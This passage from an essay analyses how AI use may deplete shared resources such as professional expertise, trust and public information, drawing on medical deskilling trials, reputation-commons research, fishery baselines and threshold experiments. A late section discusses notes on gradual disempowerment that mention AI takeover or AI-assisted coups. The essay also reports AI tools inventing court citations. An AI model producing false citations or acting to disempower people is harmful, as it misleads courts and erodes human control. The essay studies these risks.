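The only statistically significant change was that the less experienced doctors improved while they were using AI. After adjusting for differences between doctors, their results in the last phase were about the same as in the first. They hadn't lost any skill, but they also hadn't learned to see what the AI had been showing them. Some of them performed very few examinations in the last phase, and one performed only 14.

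The two studies do not quite conflict. The Norwegian margin of error allows for a fall from 28 to about 23 per cent among the experienced doctors. The Norwegian measure also excludes polyps under 5 millimetres, which may account for most of the Polish decline. Results from Japan are more reassuring about skill. *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter about a study by Okumura and colleagues, notes that doctors' unaided detection rates kept improving over three years in which they also used AI. The letter instead warns that AI may draw attention to trivial growths, because doctors in that study found more than twice as many invasive cancers without AI as with it.

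*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, treats the Polish result as an early signal that needs testing. That seems right, and the Norwegian trial, which the review did not include, makes a large general effect less likely.

These studies mostly concern people who were already competent. Lovett's argument depends more on beginners, for whom the evidence comes from short experiments. Wiles and colleagues gave people AI help during a task meant to build a skill. The participants did better with the help but had no significant advantage when they later worked alone. In two other experiments that Lovett cites, on generating ideas, little skill carried over. These results show that people can perform well with AI without learning much, but not that AI made them worse.

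An essay-writing experiment by Kosmyna and colleagues comes closer to showing harm, because people who had used AI later wrote worse without it than people who had never used it. Kallel and El Louadi consider it weak evidence because it was a small, short laboratory study. No study has yet followed beginners for the years it takes to become experts.

### Teachers and machines as sources of knowledge

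Kallel and El Louadi's most important objection to the collapse model is that Acemoglu and colleagues never measure the elasticity it depends on. An elasticity above 4 is a very strong response. Doctors, lawyers and engineers face licensing rules, lawsuits and peer judgement, so they are unlikely to stop learning because a machine gives good answers. In work that nobody checks, effort might fall much faster. Kallel and El Louadi propose measuring the elasticity by tracking what people contribute publicly as firms or teams adopt AI at different times. They also recall that Socrates feared writing would make people forgetful, and that such alarms have usually been wrong. But they accept that AI differs from writing because it can replace reasoning as well as memory.

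The model also assumes that everyone lives for one period and learns only for private benefit. In *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, Robbins argues that this leaves out older people who teach. Anthropologists think grandmothers helped humans evolve long lives by providing for the young. Robbins sees a similar role for experienced professionals, whose reward comes from their students' success or their own reputation, so AI advice does not discourage them.

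Teachers add to the public stock even if beginners make no effort, and the mathematics strongly supports Robbins on this point. In the worked example with Σ² at 0.02, a stock of 10 needs 2.5 units of new precision a period to stay level. If teachers alone supplied 0.5, the stock would settle at about 4.8 and could not collapse completely, and people would still get the general estimate right 97 per cent of the time.

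But people need training to become experts, and the senior lawyers of 2050 are the junior lawyers of the 2020s. If firms hire fewer juniors, there will be fewer senior lawyers to teach the next generation. Robbins's teachers can delay a decline for decades, but they cannot prevent it unless somebody keeps training their successors. Robbins also proposes paying senior practitioners to audit AI systems and turn the failures they find into new standards. That would give experts a role, but a firm could still leave the cost to others.

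AI systems can also add to general knowledge. Kallel and El Louadi cite AlphaFold, whose predictions of protein structures are open to every biologist. They also suggest that AI could make it easier for doctors to publish reports of difficult cases, which would add to public knowledge. Acemoglu and colleagues accept that AI produces new knowledge where a machine can check the answer, as in games, formal proofs and the search for faster algorithms. In their equation, a steady supply of such knowledge has the same effect as Robbins's teachers and rules out complete collapse. More accurate AI advice would still reduce what people contribute. Where checking is slow or expensive, AI output may mostly repeat what people already know.

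This answer works much better against the collapse model than against Lovett. In the model, everyone receives the whole public stock for free, so it doesn't matter whether a person or a machine produced it. Lovett's stock consists of people who can judge a case, and a library of new protein structures does not produce more biologists. A field could therefore accumulate results faster while fewer people in it can tell whether an AI system has applied them sensibly.

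### Better designs and less need for experts

AI could also train such people, depending on how they use it. Lovett cites work by Everett and colleagues in which doctors had to engage actively with the AI system, and their diagnoses improved. Lovett suggests that firms let beginners practise without AI first, require some unaided work, and introduce AI in stages. The Norwegian trial shows that better diagnoses with AI present are not yet evidence of lasting skill, but Lovett's approach is plausible and easy to test. It does less to fix incentives, because unaided practice is slower and a firm that insists on it pays to train people whom a rival can then hire. A professional association could require unaided practice at every firm, which is easier in medicine than in software.

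The most radical objection is that people may no longer need a shared stock of human expertise. In one randomised trial that Sánchez reviews, doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76 per cent when diagnosing written cases, and those without it scored 74 per cent. GPT-4, now several generations old, scored 92 per cent on its own. Written cases are simpler than patients, but if experts did not improve on AI's performance in most professional work, a shortage of them would matter less.

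Both accounts assume that AI still depends on human expertise. Acemoglu and colleagues assume that advice about a particular case is worthless to someone without general knowledge. That is reasonable when a person has to interpret the advice, but less so when an AI system carries out the whole task, such as investing a client's savings. If advice alone were worth 60% of the full payoff, for example, people with near-perfect AI and no general knowledge would receive about that much instead of nothing. Lovett's framework explicitly assumes that AI still needs human oversight in work with serious consequences. If it does not, the problem becomes displaced workers.

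Nobody knows whether AI will become reliable enough before the shortage arrives. If firms keep training people and AI turns out not to need them, the firms will have wasted some salaries. The mistake will be harder to correct if firms stop training people and AI still needs checking. A profession that discovers the problem in 2035 will have to wait five to twenty years for new experts, and it will have fewer people left to train them.

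## Trust as a resource that can be used up

Few patients can judge a surgeon's technique, so most have to take somebody's word for it. Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* that nobody has time to master every subject, so everyone depends on what others tell them. AI systems increasingly pass this testimony on, and sometimes produce it. If this made people less willing to believe one another, the loss would extend well beyond any one profession.

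Generalised trust is willingness to trust strangers, while institutional trust is trust in bodies such as courts, the media, science or government. The two can change independently. A person may ask a stranger on a train to watch a suitcase and still think the courts are corrupt.

Surveys usually measure generalised trust by asking whether most people can be trusted or whether one can't be too careful. They measure institutional trust by asking how much confidence people have in a named body. Economists also use a laboratory game in which one player may send money to a stranger, the experimenter triples it, and the stranger decides how much to return. Survey and game results don't always agree. People who say they trust others are often no more willing to send money, though they tend to return more. In *Alternative conceptions of generalized trust (and the foundations of the social order)*,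 Cohen finds disagreement and confusion about the concept of generalised trust despite a large body of data.

### What a cheat spends

Suppose a buyer gains 10 from an honest seller, loses 40 to a dishonest one, and cannot tell them apart beforehand. If 90 sellers in 100 are honest, the average purchase is worth 5 to the buyer. If only 80 are honest, it is worth nothing and buyers stay away. Honest newcomers and cheats can therefore both find buyers only because most other sellers are honest. Each honest seller who turns to cheating lowers the average value of a purchase by 0.5, so if ten of the 90 do so, the market closes for the remaining honest sellers too.

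*Sustaining Group Reputation* describes how societies often turn to institutions based on the reputation of a group instead of an individual when strangers will not meet again and nobody can enforce their agreement. A group member who cheats uses up trust that others built.

### The chemical industry after Bhopal

King, Lenox and Barnett argued in 2002 that firms in an industry share a "reputation commons" when outsiders cannot judge one firm separately from its rivals, so that misconduct by one lowers their opinion of all. Barnett and King tested the idea on American chemical companies in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (2008).

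In December 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed between 3,000 and 10,000 people. Insurers and the public came to see other chemical companies as dangerous too, although those companies had nothing to do with the leak. About five years later the industry's American trade association launched Responsible Care, a programme of safety commitments, plant tours and help in emergencies, and made participation a condition of membership.

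Barnett and King studied 92 accidents from 1980 to 2000, excluding Bhopal. They measured how far the share prices of other companies with chemical operations departed from expected values in the five days after each accident. Before Bhopal, an average accident cost other firms in the same line of business about 0.3 per cent of their value. Between Bhopal and Responsible Care, it cost them about 1.1 per cent. After Responsible Care, the loss was negligible.

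The firm that had the accident lost about 1.4 per cent. If it had 50 rivals of its own size in the years after Bhopal, it bore about a fortieth of the total loss, a smaller share than the tenth borne by a herder who shares a pasture with nine others.

The programme reduced the damage from accidents at member firms and protected members and non-members from it equally well, so a company could benefit without joining. But *The Role of Private Decentralized Institutions in Sustaining Industry Self-Regulation*, which used ten years of industry data, found evidence that firms took part to keep a generally useful institution going.

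Barnett and King attribute the improvement mainly to better information. Residents who had toured a plant were less likely to read a small accident as a sign of hidden danger. But earlier studies had found that member firms did not cut their pollution any faster than non-members. This suggests that an industry can regain trust without becoming much more trustworthy, although pollution is not the same as accident risk. The test covers only one industry, and other events in those years could have affected the result, but Barnett and King found no sign that people had begun to forget Bhopal.

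*Weak links and the management of reputational interdependencies* (2014) studied European chlorine companies that faced accusations of being unsafe. It treats reputation as a weak-link good, meaning that the worst performer can largely determine everyone's reputation. People who use AI face a similar problem when readers cannot tell a carefully checked document from an unchecked one. They are much less able than the companies to repair the damage, because they have no trade association and often don't know who else is in the group.

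### Trust that withers without use

The economist Albert Hirschman, quoted by FEE, an American free-market foundation, held that love, benevolence and civic spirit atrophy when people have too little occasion to exercise them and become scarce when a society relies on them too much. He rejected the idea that people use up these virtues as they use up coal. In his view, their supply isn't fixed, but it doesn't grow indefinitely with practice either.

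The sociologist Diego Gambetta applied the point about disuse to trust in 1988. FAO's *6.3 Considerations about the emergence and erosion of moral norms* quotes his argument about tit-for-tat, a strategy for repeated games in which a player cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. Somebody who distrusts everyone will never make that first cooperative move, and so misses the evidence that could change their mind. In the market above, a buyer who believes that only 75 sellers in 100 are honest expects to lose 2.5 on each purchase, so they don't buy and never find out that the true number is 95. The FAO chapter gives the example of southern Italy, which has a tradition of distrust going back to medieval times and proverbs such as "Damned is he who trusts another".

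A village can let an overgrazed pasture rest, but if Hirschman and Gambetta are right, trust weakens when people don't use it. AI agents could therefore erode trust by giving people fewer occasions to rely on one another. When a buyer's agent chooses the seller, agrees on a price and chases the refund, the buyer learns whether the agent is any good but little about whether strangers keep their word. The seller may also lose a reason to keep promises. In Dupont and Karpoff (2025), *A theory of social capital and trust*, people honour promises partly to avoid others' disapproval and partly because breaking a promise would trouble them. Both motives probably weaken when software deals for both sides.

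Intermediaries can also enable dealings that would not otherwise happen. Millions of people have slept in strangers' homes because a website held the payment and published reviews. An AI agent that screens out fraud might likewise make its user willing to buy from more strangers. Much of the user's trust would then be in the intermediary, which is a gain as long as the intermediary deserves it. Nobody has followed people for long enough to know whether delegating such dealings makes them warier of strangers, so the danger that trust weakens from disuse is a reasonable conjecture, with less evidence behind it than the dangers from abuse.

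### Cheap letters, doubtful recordings and unchecked work

A tailored job application, like a long letter to a planning office, used to signal interest because it took effort to write. Anaïs Galdin and Jesse Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, studied this signal on Freelancer.com, a site where employers hire people for short jobs. Employers were willing to pay noticeably more for workers whose applications closely fitted the job, but not after AI writing tools arrived. When Galdin and Silbert simulated a market in which written applications carried no information, employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19 per cent less often and the least able fifth 14 per cent more often. In such a market, able applicants lose out even if nobody lies and they still write their own applications.

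Imitation also casts doubt on genuine evidence. If viewers know that anyone can fake a recording, a guilty person can dismiss a real one as fake, an advantage that legal scholars call the liar's dividend. *The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2025) reports five survey experiments in which more than 15,000 American adults read about real political scandals, along with made-up responses from the politicians involved. Politicians kept more support by falsely calling the story misinformation than by apologising or saying nothing. These false claims worked against written reports but largely failed against video, and they did not lower people's general trust in the media. The data were collected before AI video became convincing, so the result for video may no longer hold.

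The third danger can arise without anyone meaning to deceive. A worker passes on an AI-written report without checking it, and the recipient assumes that somebody has. Marchal and colleagues worry about longer chains, in which AI agents rely on other agents and human review becomes obsolete. In a 2025 survey of 1,150 American office workers by BetterUp Labs and Stanford's Social Media Lab, 40 per cent said that in the past month they had received AI-generated work that looked finished but wasn't much use. Asked about colleagues who sent such work, 42 per cent said they now considered them less trustworthy. Both figures are self-reported, and BetterUp sells workplace coaching, but these respondents lost trust in the sender, which gives senders some reason to check.

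### The delegation-verification dilemma

That reason may be too weak. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (Hila, 2026) models the choice as a prisoner's dilemma in which each user either checks AI output when the task requires it or accepts whatever is good enough to pass. The table gives Hila's symbols, with numbers from an invented case in which two colleagues share a report. Checking one's own half takes effort worth 5 and makes the report more reliable, which is worth 3 to each of them. The first entry in each cell is the worker's payoff.

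| | Colleague checks | Colleague does not check |
|---|---|---|
| **Worker checks** | R, R (1, 1) | S, T (−2, 3) |
| **Worker does not check** | T, S (3, −2) | P, P (0, 0) |

Hila requires only that T is greater than R, R greater than P, and P greater than S. Whatever the colleague does, the worker gets 2 more by not checking. Both therefore skip the check and get 0, although each would get 1 if both checked.

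In this example, the trap exists only while the effort of a check is between 3 and 6. Below 3, checking is worthwhile for each person alone, and above 6 it isn't worthwhile even for the pair. If 100 people rely on the report, the upper limit rises to 300, just as more herders widen the range of damage in Hardin's pasture. Better AI could remove the dilemma by making checking easy enough that everyone does it, or by making errors so rare that skipping the check is sensible. However, Hila expects fluent output to work against the careful user, because confident prose looks competent whether or not it is accurate, and the user has to find out which it is.

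Hila describes three states in which a whole population might settle:

- **Delegation lock-in.** Careful users give up checking because they cannot keep pace with those who don't. This state may break down if errors multiply and nobody can tell good work from bad.
- **Stratified assurance.** A persistent minority goes on checking, either because they want to understand the work or because they dislike relying on it blindly. Discussion among colleagues can support them.
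- **High-integrity provenance.** Organisations require people to disclose AI use and record where information came from, and they back this with audits and penalties.

The middle state depends on people having different preferences, since nobody with the payoffs in the table would keep checking. The last state depends on changing the payoffs, and here any penalty above 2 for failing to check would be enough if inspectors could reliably detect the failure.

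Hila adds a formula for why people might stay locked in. With n users, the benefit of delegating is

P(n)/C + r × n

P(n) is the quality of the results when there are n users, C is the effort they take, and r is what each user gains from every other person working in the same way. Quality falls once n passes some threshold, because errors spread and people lose the ability to spot them. Suppose C is 10 and r is 0.05. An early user who gets quality of 90 has a benefit of about 90/10, or 9. If quality drops to 60 by the time there are 100 users, each has a benefit of about 60/10 + 100 × 0.05, or 11. Each user is then better off than the early user was, even though quality has fallen by a third.

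The formula probably overstates the trap. It counts a gain from working like everyone else that does not depend on quality, so with 100 users, delegation would still be worth 5 even if its output had no value. Real customers would leave before quality fell that far. The analysis is also entirely theoretical, with no data on how many people check or how much effort checking takes.

### The price of admitting it

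Hila treats disclosure in a small team as an easier problem than checking. Each member does best by disclosing AI use if everyone else does, and by keeping quiet if nobody else does. The team therefore only needs to agree on which it prefers, which it can do by talking.

Disclosing AI use seems to reduce trust. *The transparency dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) reports 13 experiments in which participants consistently put less trust in people, such as professors, managers and designers, who said they had used AI than in those who did not say so. For example, students' trust in a professor who admitted grading with AI was about 16 per cent lower. The loss of trust remained when disclosure was compulsory, so a rule that makes everyone disclose may not prevent it. It was smaller, but still present, among people who liked technology and thought it accurate.

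Participants reacted even worse when a third party exposed the AI use. Whether a person benefits from staying silent therefore depends on the risk of discovery. If disclosure lowers trust by 16 units and exposure lowers it by 24, a person who cares only about reputation will keep quiet unless the chance of exposure is above two in three. Each person who keeps quiet and is found out gives others more reason to suspect everyone.

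Suspicion of AI use does harm even when it is mistaken. In a 2023 study by Hohenstein and colleagues, pairs of people chatted by text, some with AI-suggested replies. The suggestions made conversations more positive, and partners rated people who used them as more cooperative. But partners gave worse ratings to people they suspected of using AI. These experiments show that suspected or admitted AI use lowers trust in a particular person, but not that participants trusted strangers less afterwards.

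### Courts and invented citations

Judges rely on lawyers to cite real cases, because checking every citation would slow every hearing. In June 2025 the High Court in London examined a claim for about £89 million against Qatar National Bank. The claimant had used AI tools to help with legal research, and his solicitor relied on the results without checking them. Of the 45 cases cited, 18 did not exist. The judges warned that lawyers who put false material before a court could face contempt proceedings.

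Courts have made the same mistake. In July 2025 two American federal judges, Julien Neals in New Jersey and Henry Wingate in Mississippi, withdrew orders that contained serious errors. They later told the chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee that an intern in one office and a law clerk in the other had used AI, and that the drafts had been issued before the usual review.

Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, keeps a database of decisions in which courts found or suspected material invented by AI. It had passed 500 entries by the end of 2025. The count rises when lawyers use AI more, but also when judges look harder, so it doesn't measure the error rate. The harm to careful lawyers is easier to see. Once opponents and judges have reason to check every citation, an honest lawyer's word saves them less work. But unlike most strangers online, lawyers sign their documents and need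 a licence to practise, so courts can identify and punish whoever filed a false citation.

### Declines that began before AI

Citations invented by AI cannot explain most of the fall in Americans' confidence in their courts. Gallup recorded a drop from 59 per cent in 2020 to 35 per cent in 2024, but the first widely reported case of such citations came only in 2023. There was also bitter political conflict over judges and prosecutions during this period.

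The decline in trust in strangers is much older. Philanthropy Roundtable's *Bowling with Strangers*, a review of the political scientist Robert Putnam's work, dates its start to the mid-1960s, after two decades of growth. In the General Social Survey, the share of Americans who said most people can be trusted fell from 46 per cent in 1972 to 34 per cent in 2018, four years before ChatGPT. A Pew Research Center survey in 2023 and 2024 also found 34 per cent. AI did not cause the long decline, and the figure was no lower after AI's first year or so of wide use.

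That is weak reassurance, because people may stop trusting job applications, recordings or calls from unknown numbers while still believing that most others are honest. A single question about people in general would miss this change.

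## Observing whether a shared resource is degrading

Farmers in Törbel could see when their summer pasture was thinning, but people who share a pool of experts, or a general readiness to trust strangers, have no comparable visible sign. This matters because users who hold back give up something now and benefit only if the resource is in danger. A herder who cannot tell whether the grass is recovering doesn't know whether keeping a cow at home helped, or whether a neighbour who wants a stricter limit is right.

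*Revisiting the Commons* (Ostrom, Burger and colleagues, 1999) says that users can more easily judge what they would gain from organising when they have reliable indicators of the resource's condition and can roughly predict its yield. Trees stay in place and can be counted, but migratory fish are much harder to assess, as is irrigation water in a system without a reservoir. *The Struggle to Govern the Commons* (Dietz, Ostrom and Stern, 2003) adds that governance is easier when resources, technology and the number of users change at a moderate pace. Last year's measurement is then still a fair guide, and a rule has time to show results before conditions change too much. Better instruments can also make a hidden resource easier to manage, as advances in measuring underground water did.

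Monitoring a shared resource is a separate task from monitoring its users. A guard in Castellón could catch a farmer who took water out of turn, but even if every farmer obeyed the rules, the rules might let them take too much in total. Fishery managers who record every catch know how much the boats have landed, but they still have to estimate how many fish are left in the sea.

### How good catches hid the loss of the cod

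Canada misjudged the state of its northern cod stock. After the stock nearly collapsed, Canada took exclusive control of fishing within 200 miles of its coast in 1977. During the 1980s, government scientists believed the stock was recovering, so officials set generous catch limits, licensed more fishers and subsidised new boats. The stock then collapsed, and the government banned all fishing for northern cod.

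Dietz and colleagues list several errors in the stock assessments. The scientists treated distinct populations as one stock, ignored how much the number of young fish varied from year to year, and adjusted their estimates to fit the offshore fleet's landings. Inshore fishers were catching smaller and smaller fish and doubted the official figures, but the assessments left out what they knew.

Landings can mislead even when everyone reports them honestly. *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012) points out that the catch for a given amount of fishing may give no warning of a crash, because boats improve or some fish crowd together. For example, a stock of 1,000 tonnes might swim in ten shoals of 100 tonnes each. If the stock falls to 300 tonnes and the survivors gather in three shoals of 100, a boat with good sonar fills its hold almost as fast as before.

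Reports can also be wrong. According to *The Catches of Global Marine Fisheries* (Pauly, 2016), the world's catch has been falling since the late 1980s, but over-reporting by China hid the decline for years.

### Shifting baselines

In 1995, the fisheries biologist Daniel Pauly described a further problem, which he called shifting baseline syndrome. Each generation of fisheries scientists took the stocks at the start of its career as normal and measured later losses from there. A stock that halves in each of three generations has lost seven-eighths of its fish, but no generation has seen more than half of its starting stock disappear.

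Pauly illustrates shifting baselines with photographs of anglers posing beside their catch at Key West, Florida, in 1956, the 1980s and 2007. The anglers look equally pleased in all three periods. Loren McClenachan, who collected the photographs, estimated that the average trophy fish shrank from about 20 to 2.3 kilograms.

Researchers later tested the idea by asking 108 fishers from three generations in Mexico's Gulf of California which species and fishing grounds had once been plentiful and were now depleted. The oldest fishers listed five times as many species and four times as many grounds as the youngest. On their best day ever, the oldest had caught up to 25 times as many Gulf grouper as the young fishers had on theirs. Few of the young fishers realised that large fish had ever been common. In Brazil, *Local Ecological Knowledge and Scientific Data Reveal Overexploitation by Multigear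 Artisanal Fisheries* reports that 73 per cent of older beach-net fishers considered one shark species overexploited, while beginners thought it was naturally rare.

Memories can be exaggerated, and someone who has fished for 50 years has had more chances of an exceptional day than someone who has fished for five. These biases would have to be very large to explain a 25-fold difference, but they are a good reason to prefer written records to memory.

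Some of the resources that AI may erode have better records than fisheries do. Stack Overflow's monthly question counts begin before the site's peak, and American surveys have asked about trust in strangers since 1972. Unaided professional skill is harder to track. Once every trainee in a hospital has learned with AI, the hospital has no comparable trainees who learned without it. The baseline has to come from before adoption, and in many professions that period is ending or already over.

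### Experiments with an unknown limit

Laboratory experiments can isolate the effect of poor information, which is hard to separate in the field from everything else that differs between one commons and another. Budescu, Rapoport and Suleiman (1990), in *Resource dilemmas with environmental uncertainty and asymmetric players*, had people privately request points from a common pool. If the requests together exceeded the pool, nobody got anything. Players knew only the range of possible pool sizes, all equally likely.

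*Environmental uncertainty in commons dilemmas* (Mantilla, 2018) describes the game as having five players and a pool that averaged 500 points. In theory, when the range of possible pool sizes is wide, a self-interested player should request the largest possible pool divided by one more than the number of players. The table shows the results of following that rule and the results players could expect if they instead agreed on the best total.

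| Possible size of the pool | Total that self-interested players request | Chance that the pool is big enough | Expected points each | Expected points each with the best agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 500 | 100% | 100 | 100 |
| 250 to 750 | 625 | 25% | 31 | 56 |
| 0 to 1,000 | 833 | 17% | 28 | 50 |

Uncertainty therefore makes even the best agreement worth less and leads people who act separately to ask for more. Budescu and colleagues found that requests rose with uncertainty, and that players overestimated the pool and expected others to ask for more. A later experiment with narrower ranges gave less clear results. In theory, a little uncertainty should make people more cautious and a lot should make them less cautious, but only 31 of 60 participants behaved that way.

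Mantilla reviewed 33 such studies and found that uncertainty about the resource made groups do worse in most settings. In one study, players drawing water from a reservoir of unknown size received a warning that it was nearly exhausted. They took less for three rounds and then, since the water had not run out, went back to taking as much as before.

Barrett and Dannenberg studied a danger threshold instead of a pool. They put 400 students into groups of ten. Each student could contribute up to ten chips costing €0.10 each and ten costing €1 each. Every chip contributed paid €0.05 to each member of the group. If the group's total fell short of a threshold, each member lost about €15. The students could propose a group target and pledge an amount, but neither was binding.

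When groups knew that the threshold was 150 chips, 18 of 20 reached it. When they knew only that it was between 100 and 200, 16 of 20 contributed so little that disaster was certain, and in the other four it was at least 80 per cent likely. On average, the 20 groups that knew only the range proposed a higher target than the others, about 166 chips, but contributed fewer than 80. Some groups also knew only that the loss would be between €10 and €20, but this uncertainty made no significant difference.

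The payoffs explain the contrast. In a group on course for exactly 150, a student who holds back one expensive chip saves €1 and loses €15. If the threshold could be anywhere between 100 and 200, one more chip in that range lowers the chance of disaster by one percentage point. That is worth €0.15 to the student, plus the €0.05 that every chip pays, so the student spends €1 to get back €0.20. The same chip is worth €2 to the whole group, so uncertainty turns a coordination problem back into the dilemma of Hardin's pasture, where each person gains by doing what harms the group.

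Better science would help only if it located the threshold very precisely. A follow-up by the same researchers, *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, tested narrower ranges. No group avoided disaster when the threshold could lie anywhere between 140 and 160, but 40 per cent did when it could lie between 145 and 155. On the payoffs above, an expensive chip returns €0.80 to its buyer in the wider range and €1.55 in the narrower one, so it is worth its price only in the narrower range.

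Real groups may get better information as danger approaches. Hurlstone, White and Newell, in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals, and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, tested this with 240 people in groups of six, who contributed money over ten rounds. Groups that knew the threshold was $120 had a 90 per cent chance of avoiding disaster. Groups told only that it lay between $0 and $240 had a 42 per cent chance. A surprise announcement halfway through that it lay between $84 and $156 did not help (38 per cent). Narrowing the range to $108 to $132 raised the chance to 61 per cent, although the improvement was not statistically significant with ten groups per condition. A group in that last condition could have guaranteed its safety by contributing an average of $22 each. Most groups stopped at around $20 each, and only two in ten reached the safe total.

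Nobody knows whether information, expertise or trust has a threshold of this kind. Buyers in the earlier example stay away once fewer than 80 sellers in 100 are honest, and the model by Acemoglu and colleagues has a tipping point, but both are theoretical. Hurlstone and colleagues cite evidence that groups cooperate more when facing an uncertain threshold than when facing none, so people may have even less reason to hold back if these resources decline smoothly. Telling people the odds may not help either. In *Experimental evidence of common pool resource use in the presence of uncertainty*, Ahsanuzzaman, Palm-Forster and Suter (2022) found that groups used about as much of a shared resource whether or not they knew how likely each threshold was, but used less when their members could talk to each other.

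### Gauges for information, expertise and trust

Observers can only measure these three resources indirectly. For information, the obvious measure is the share of new text written by AI. Graphite, a search-marketing firm, ran a commercial detector on 65,000 English-language articles published between January 2020 and May 2025. The detector classified about half of the newest articles as AI-written, and that share had levelled off over the last year. The table lists this result alongside measures from earlier sections.

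| Resource | Indicator | Figure and method | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | Share of articles classified as AI-written | About half by May 2025, from one detector | Newer AI text may escape detection, and a page nobody reads counts as much as a popular one |
| Information | New public questions | 969 on Stack Overflow in September 2026, a full count | Some people may no longer need to ask because old answers suffice |
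| Expertise | Results with the AI switched off | Experienced Norwegian doctors found polyps in 27.2% of colonoscopies after a period with AI, and 28.3% before it | Small samples hide small declines |
| Expertise | Employment of beginners | 19% below the level expected from less exposed occupations, from US payroll records to June 2026 | It counts people entering a profession, not what they learn |
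| Trust | Answers to surveys | 34% of Americans said most people can be trusted in 2023–24 | A general question misses distrust of particular things, such as recordings |
| Trust | What people pay for a signal | Employers on Freelancer.com stopped paying more for closely tailored applications | It covers one market |

Detector errors can distort a trend as well as a single figure. Graphite's detector wrongly flagged 4.2 per cent of articles from before ChatGPT and missed 0.6 per cent of a test set written by GPT-4o. If those rates held everywhere, a flagged share of 50 per cent would mean a true share of 48 per cent. If newer models and light editing caused the detector to miss 40 per cent of AI text, the same flagged share would mean a true share of 82 per cent. The levelling off that Graphite found could be real, or the share of AI text could still be growing while the detector misses more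 of it. False alarms also depend on who is writing. In 2023 Liang and colleagues tested seven detectors on essays that non-native speakers had written for an English examination, and on average the detectors wrongly flagged 61 per cent of them as AI-written.

Tests of unaided skill are more direct, but they need a lot of data. Researchers would need about 3,400 examinations before the change and another 3,400 after it to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall from 28 to 25 per cent in the share of colonoscopies that find a polyp. The whole Norwegian trial had about 5,000. Switching off a useful system may also harm patients. Testing people on recorded or simulated cases avoids that problem, but they may try harder in a test than in their ordinary work.

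Surveys are slow to detect a loss of trust. The long American decline in trust in strangers averaged about a quarter of a percentage point a year, so repeated surveys of 1,000 people, each with a margin of error of about three points, would take more than a decade to register it. A fall in trust is not always bad, because if fraud has increased, people who trust less are better informed. Trust can also rise without better conduct, as when the chemical industry regained investors' confidence without cutting its pollution any faster. A useful measure would compare how much people trust something with how much it deserves their trust.

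The quality of finished work may be the most tempting indicator and the least reliable. A hospital whose AI system finds most growths will report good results while its doctors' own skill declines, much as Canada's offshore fleet landed plenty of cod while the stock shrank. In the model by Acemoglu and colleagues, a community can lose half its general knowledge while its answers stay almost as good as before. National averages add to the problem, as they did when scientists counted several cod populations as one. A steady average for all doctors could hide a steep fall in skill among those who trained after AI arrived.

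### Waiting for problems to emerge

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the paper by Kulveit and colleagues, makes a case for postponing work on gradual risks. An AI takeover or an AI-assisted coup might become apparent too late to stop, but people could study a gradual decline as it happened and, with powerful AI to help them, respond far better than they could today. In the extreme case, if everyone were losing power, everyone would have an enormous incentive to act.

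The argument from incentives is the weakest part. Every student in Barrett and Dannenberg's groups stood to lose about €15, and when the threshold was uncertain, almost all of them were certain to lose it. The notes describe a different situation, in which a few heads of state and AI companies deal with one another repeatedly and truthful AI advisers warn them of the danger. Repetition may well help, since the ten-round groups with an uncertain threshold did better than those that played once. But the millions of people who decide whether to post an answer or check a document cannot bargain as a few leaders can.

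The argument from gradualness depends on whether a decline shows early and whether people can reverse it. Curl's maintainers noticed the extra security reports at once, and a month's pause brought relief within days, so waiting was reasonable in that case. Stack Overflow meets only the first condition. Anyone could see the number of new questions fall month by month, but nearly four years after ChatGPT's release nobody had reversed the decline. Changes in trust take longer to notice, and if Gambetta is right, lost trust is also slow to recover.

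Expertise does worst on both counts because a shortage of experts appears only after a delay. Suppose a profession's skill declines by 3 per cent a year and its tests can detect a fall of 10 per cent. The profession notices after about four years. If it then takes two years to agree on a remedy and ten to train new experts, skill will have fallen by nearly 40 per cent before the first of them arrives, even though the decline was gradual throughout.

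AI might shorten the delay by training people faster, or it might make their skill unnecessary. Even people who expect this have reason to start measuring now, because responding to problems as they emerge requires a baseline from before they emerged.

### AI as a monitoring instrument

AI could reduce the human labor that much of this measurement requires. Han and colleagues used an AI system to grade programming questions, which would have taken human experts months. Similar systems could check whether citations exist or track the quality of reference articles in hundreds of languages.

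Communities may not monitor a shared resource even when measuring it is cheap. EGAP's *Adoption of Community Monitoring Improves Common Pool Resource Management Across Contexts* summarises research in six countries, where community monitoring significantly reduced use of shared resources and taught users more about managing them. One of those resources was groundwater in rural Brazil. *Understanding uptake of community groundwater monitoring in rural Brazil* reports that few of the 80 communities in that study took up monitoring despite careful preparation, and that uptake was less likely where people found it hard to coordinate.

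Someone also has to check the model that grades the questions, because if a company updates it, a change in the grades may reflect the new model and not the questions. Researchers can guard against this by keeping the old version and having people grade a random sample. About 450 items are enough to estimate an error rate of 5 per cent to within two percentage points. The people grading have to be competent, however, so this check becomes harder as a profession loses its experts.

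An AI company has the best data on how people use its systems and a stake in what those data show. Ostrom and colleagues warn that people may exploit disagreements over a resource's condition to promote policies that favour themselves. In the communities that Cox and colleagues reviewed, having monitors who answered to the resource's users was one of the features most clearly associated with success. This is an argument for giving professional bodies, volunteer editors or independent researchers access to the company's data.

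During a dispute over the Mississippi River, Army engineers, wildlife officials, landowners, environmental groups and academics built a computer model of the river together and tested it against historical records. Dietz and colleagues report that most of them came to trust the model, and that they agreed on how to manage the river with far less conflict than before. People who depend on an AI system's measurements could likewise test the system together on past cases with known outcomes.

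## Absentee owners and hired agents as users of a commons

An owner who lives in town and pays somebody else to graze the cattle cannot check measurements of the pasture against what they see every day, as people who live beside it can. People who delegate to AI are in a similar position, because when their agent reads ten websites or files a bug report, they use shared resources without visiting them. Researchers have studied absentee herd owners in Africa and Asia for decades, and these studies are the closest field evidence on what happens to a commons when its users act through others.

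### The case against absentee owners

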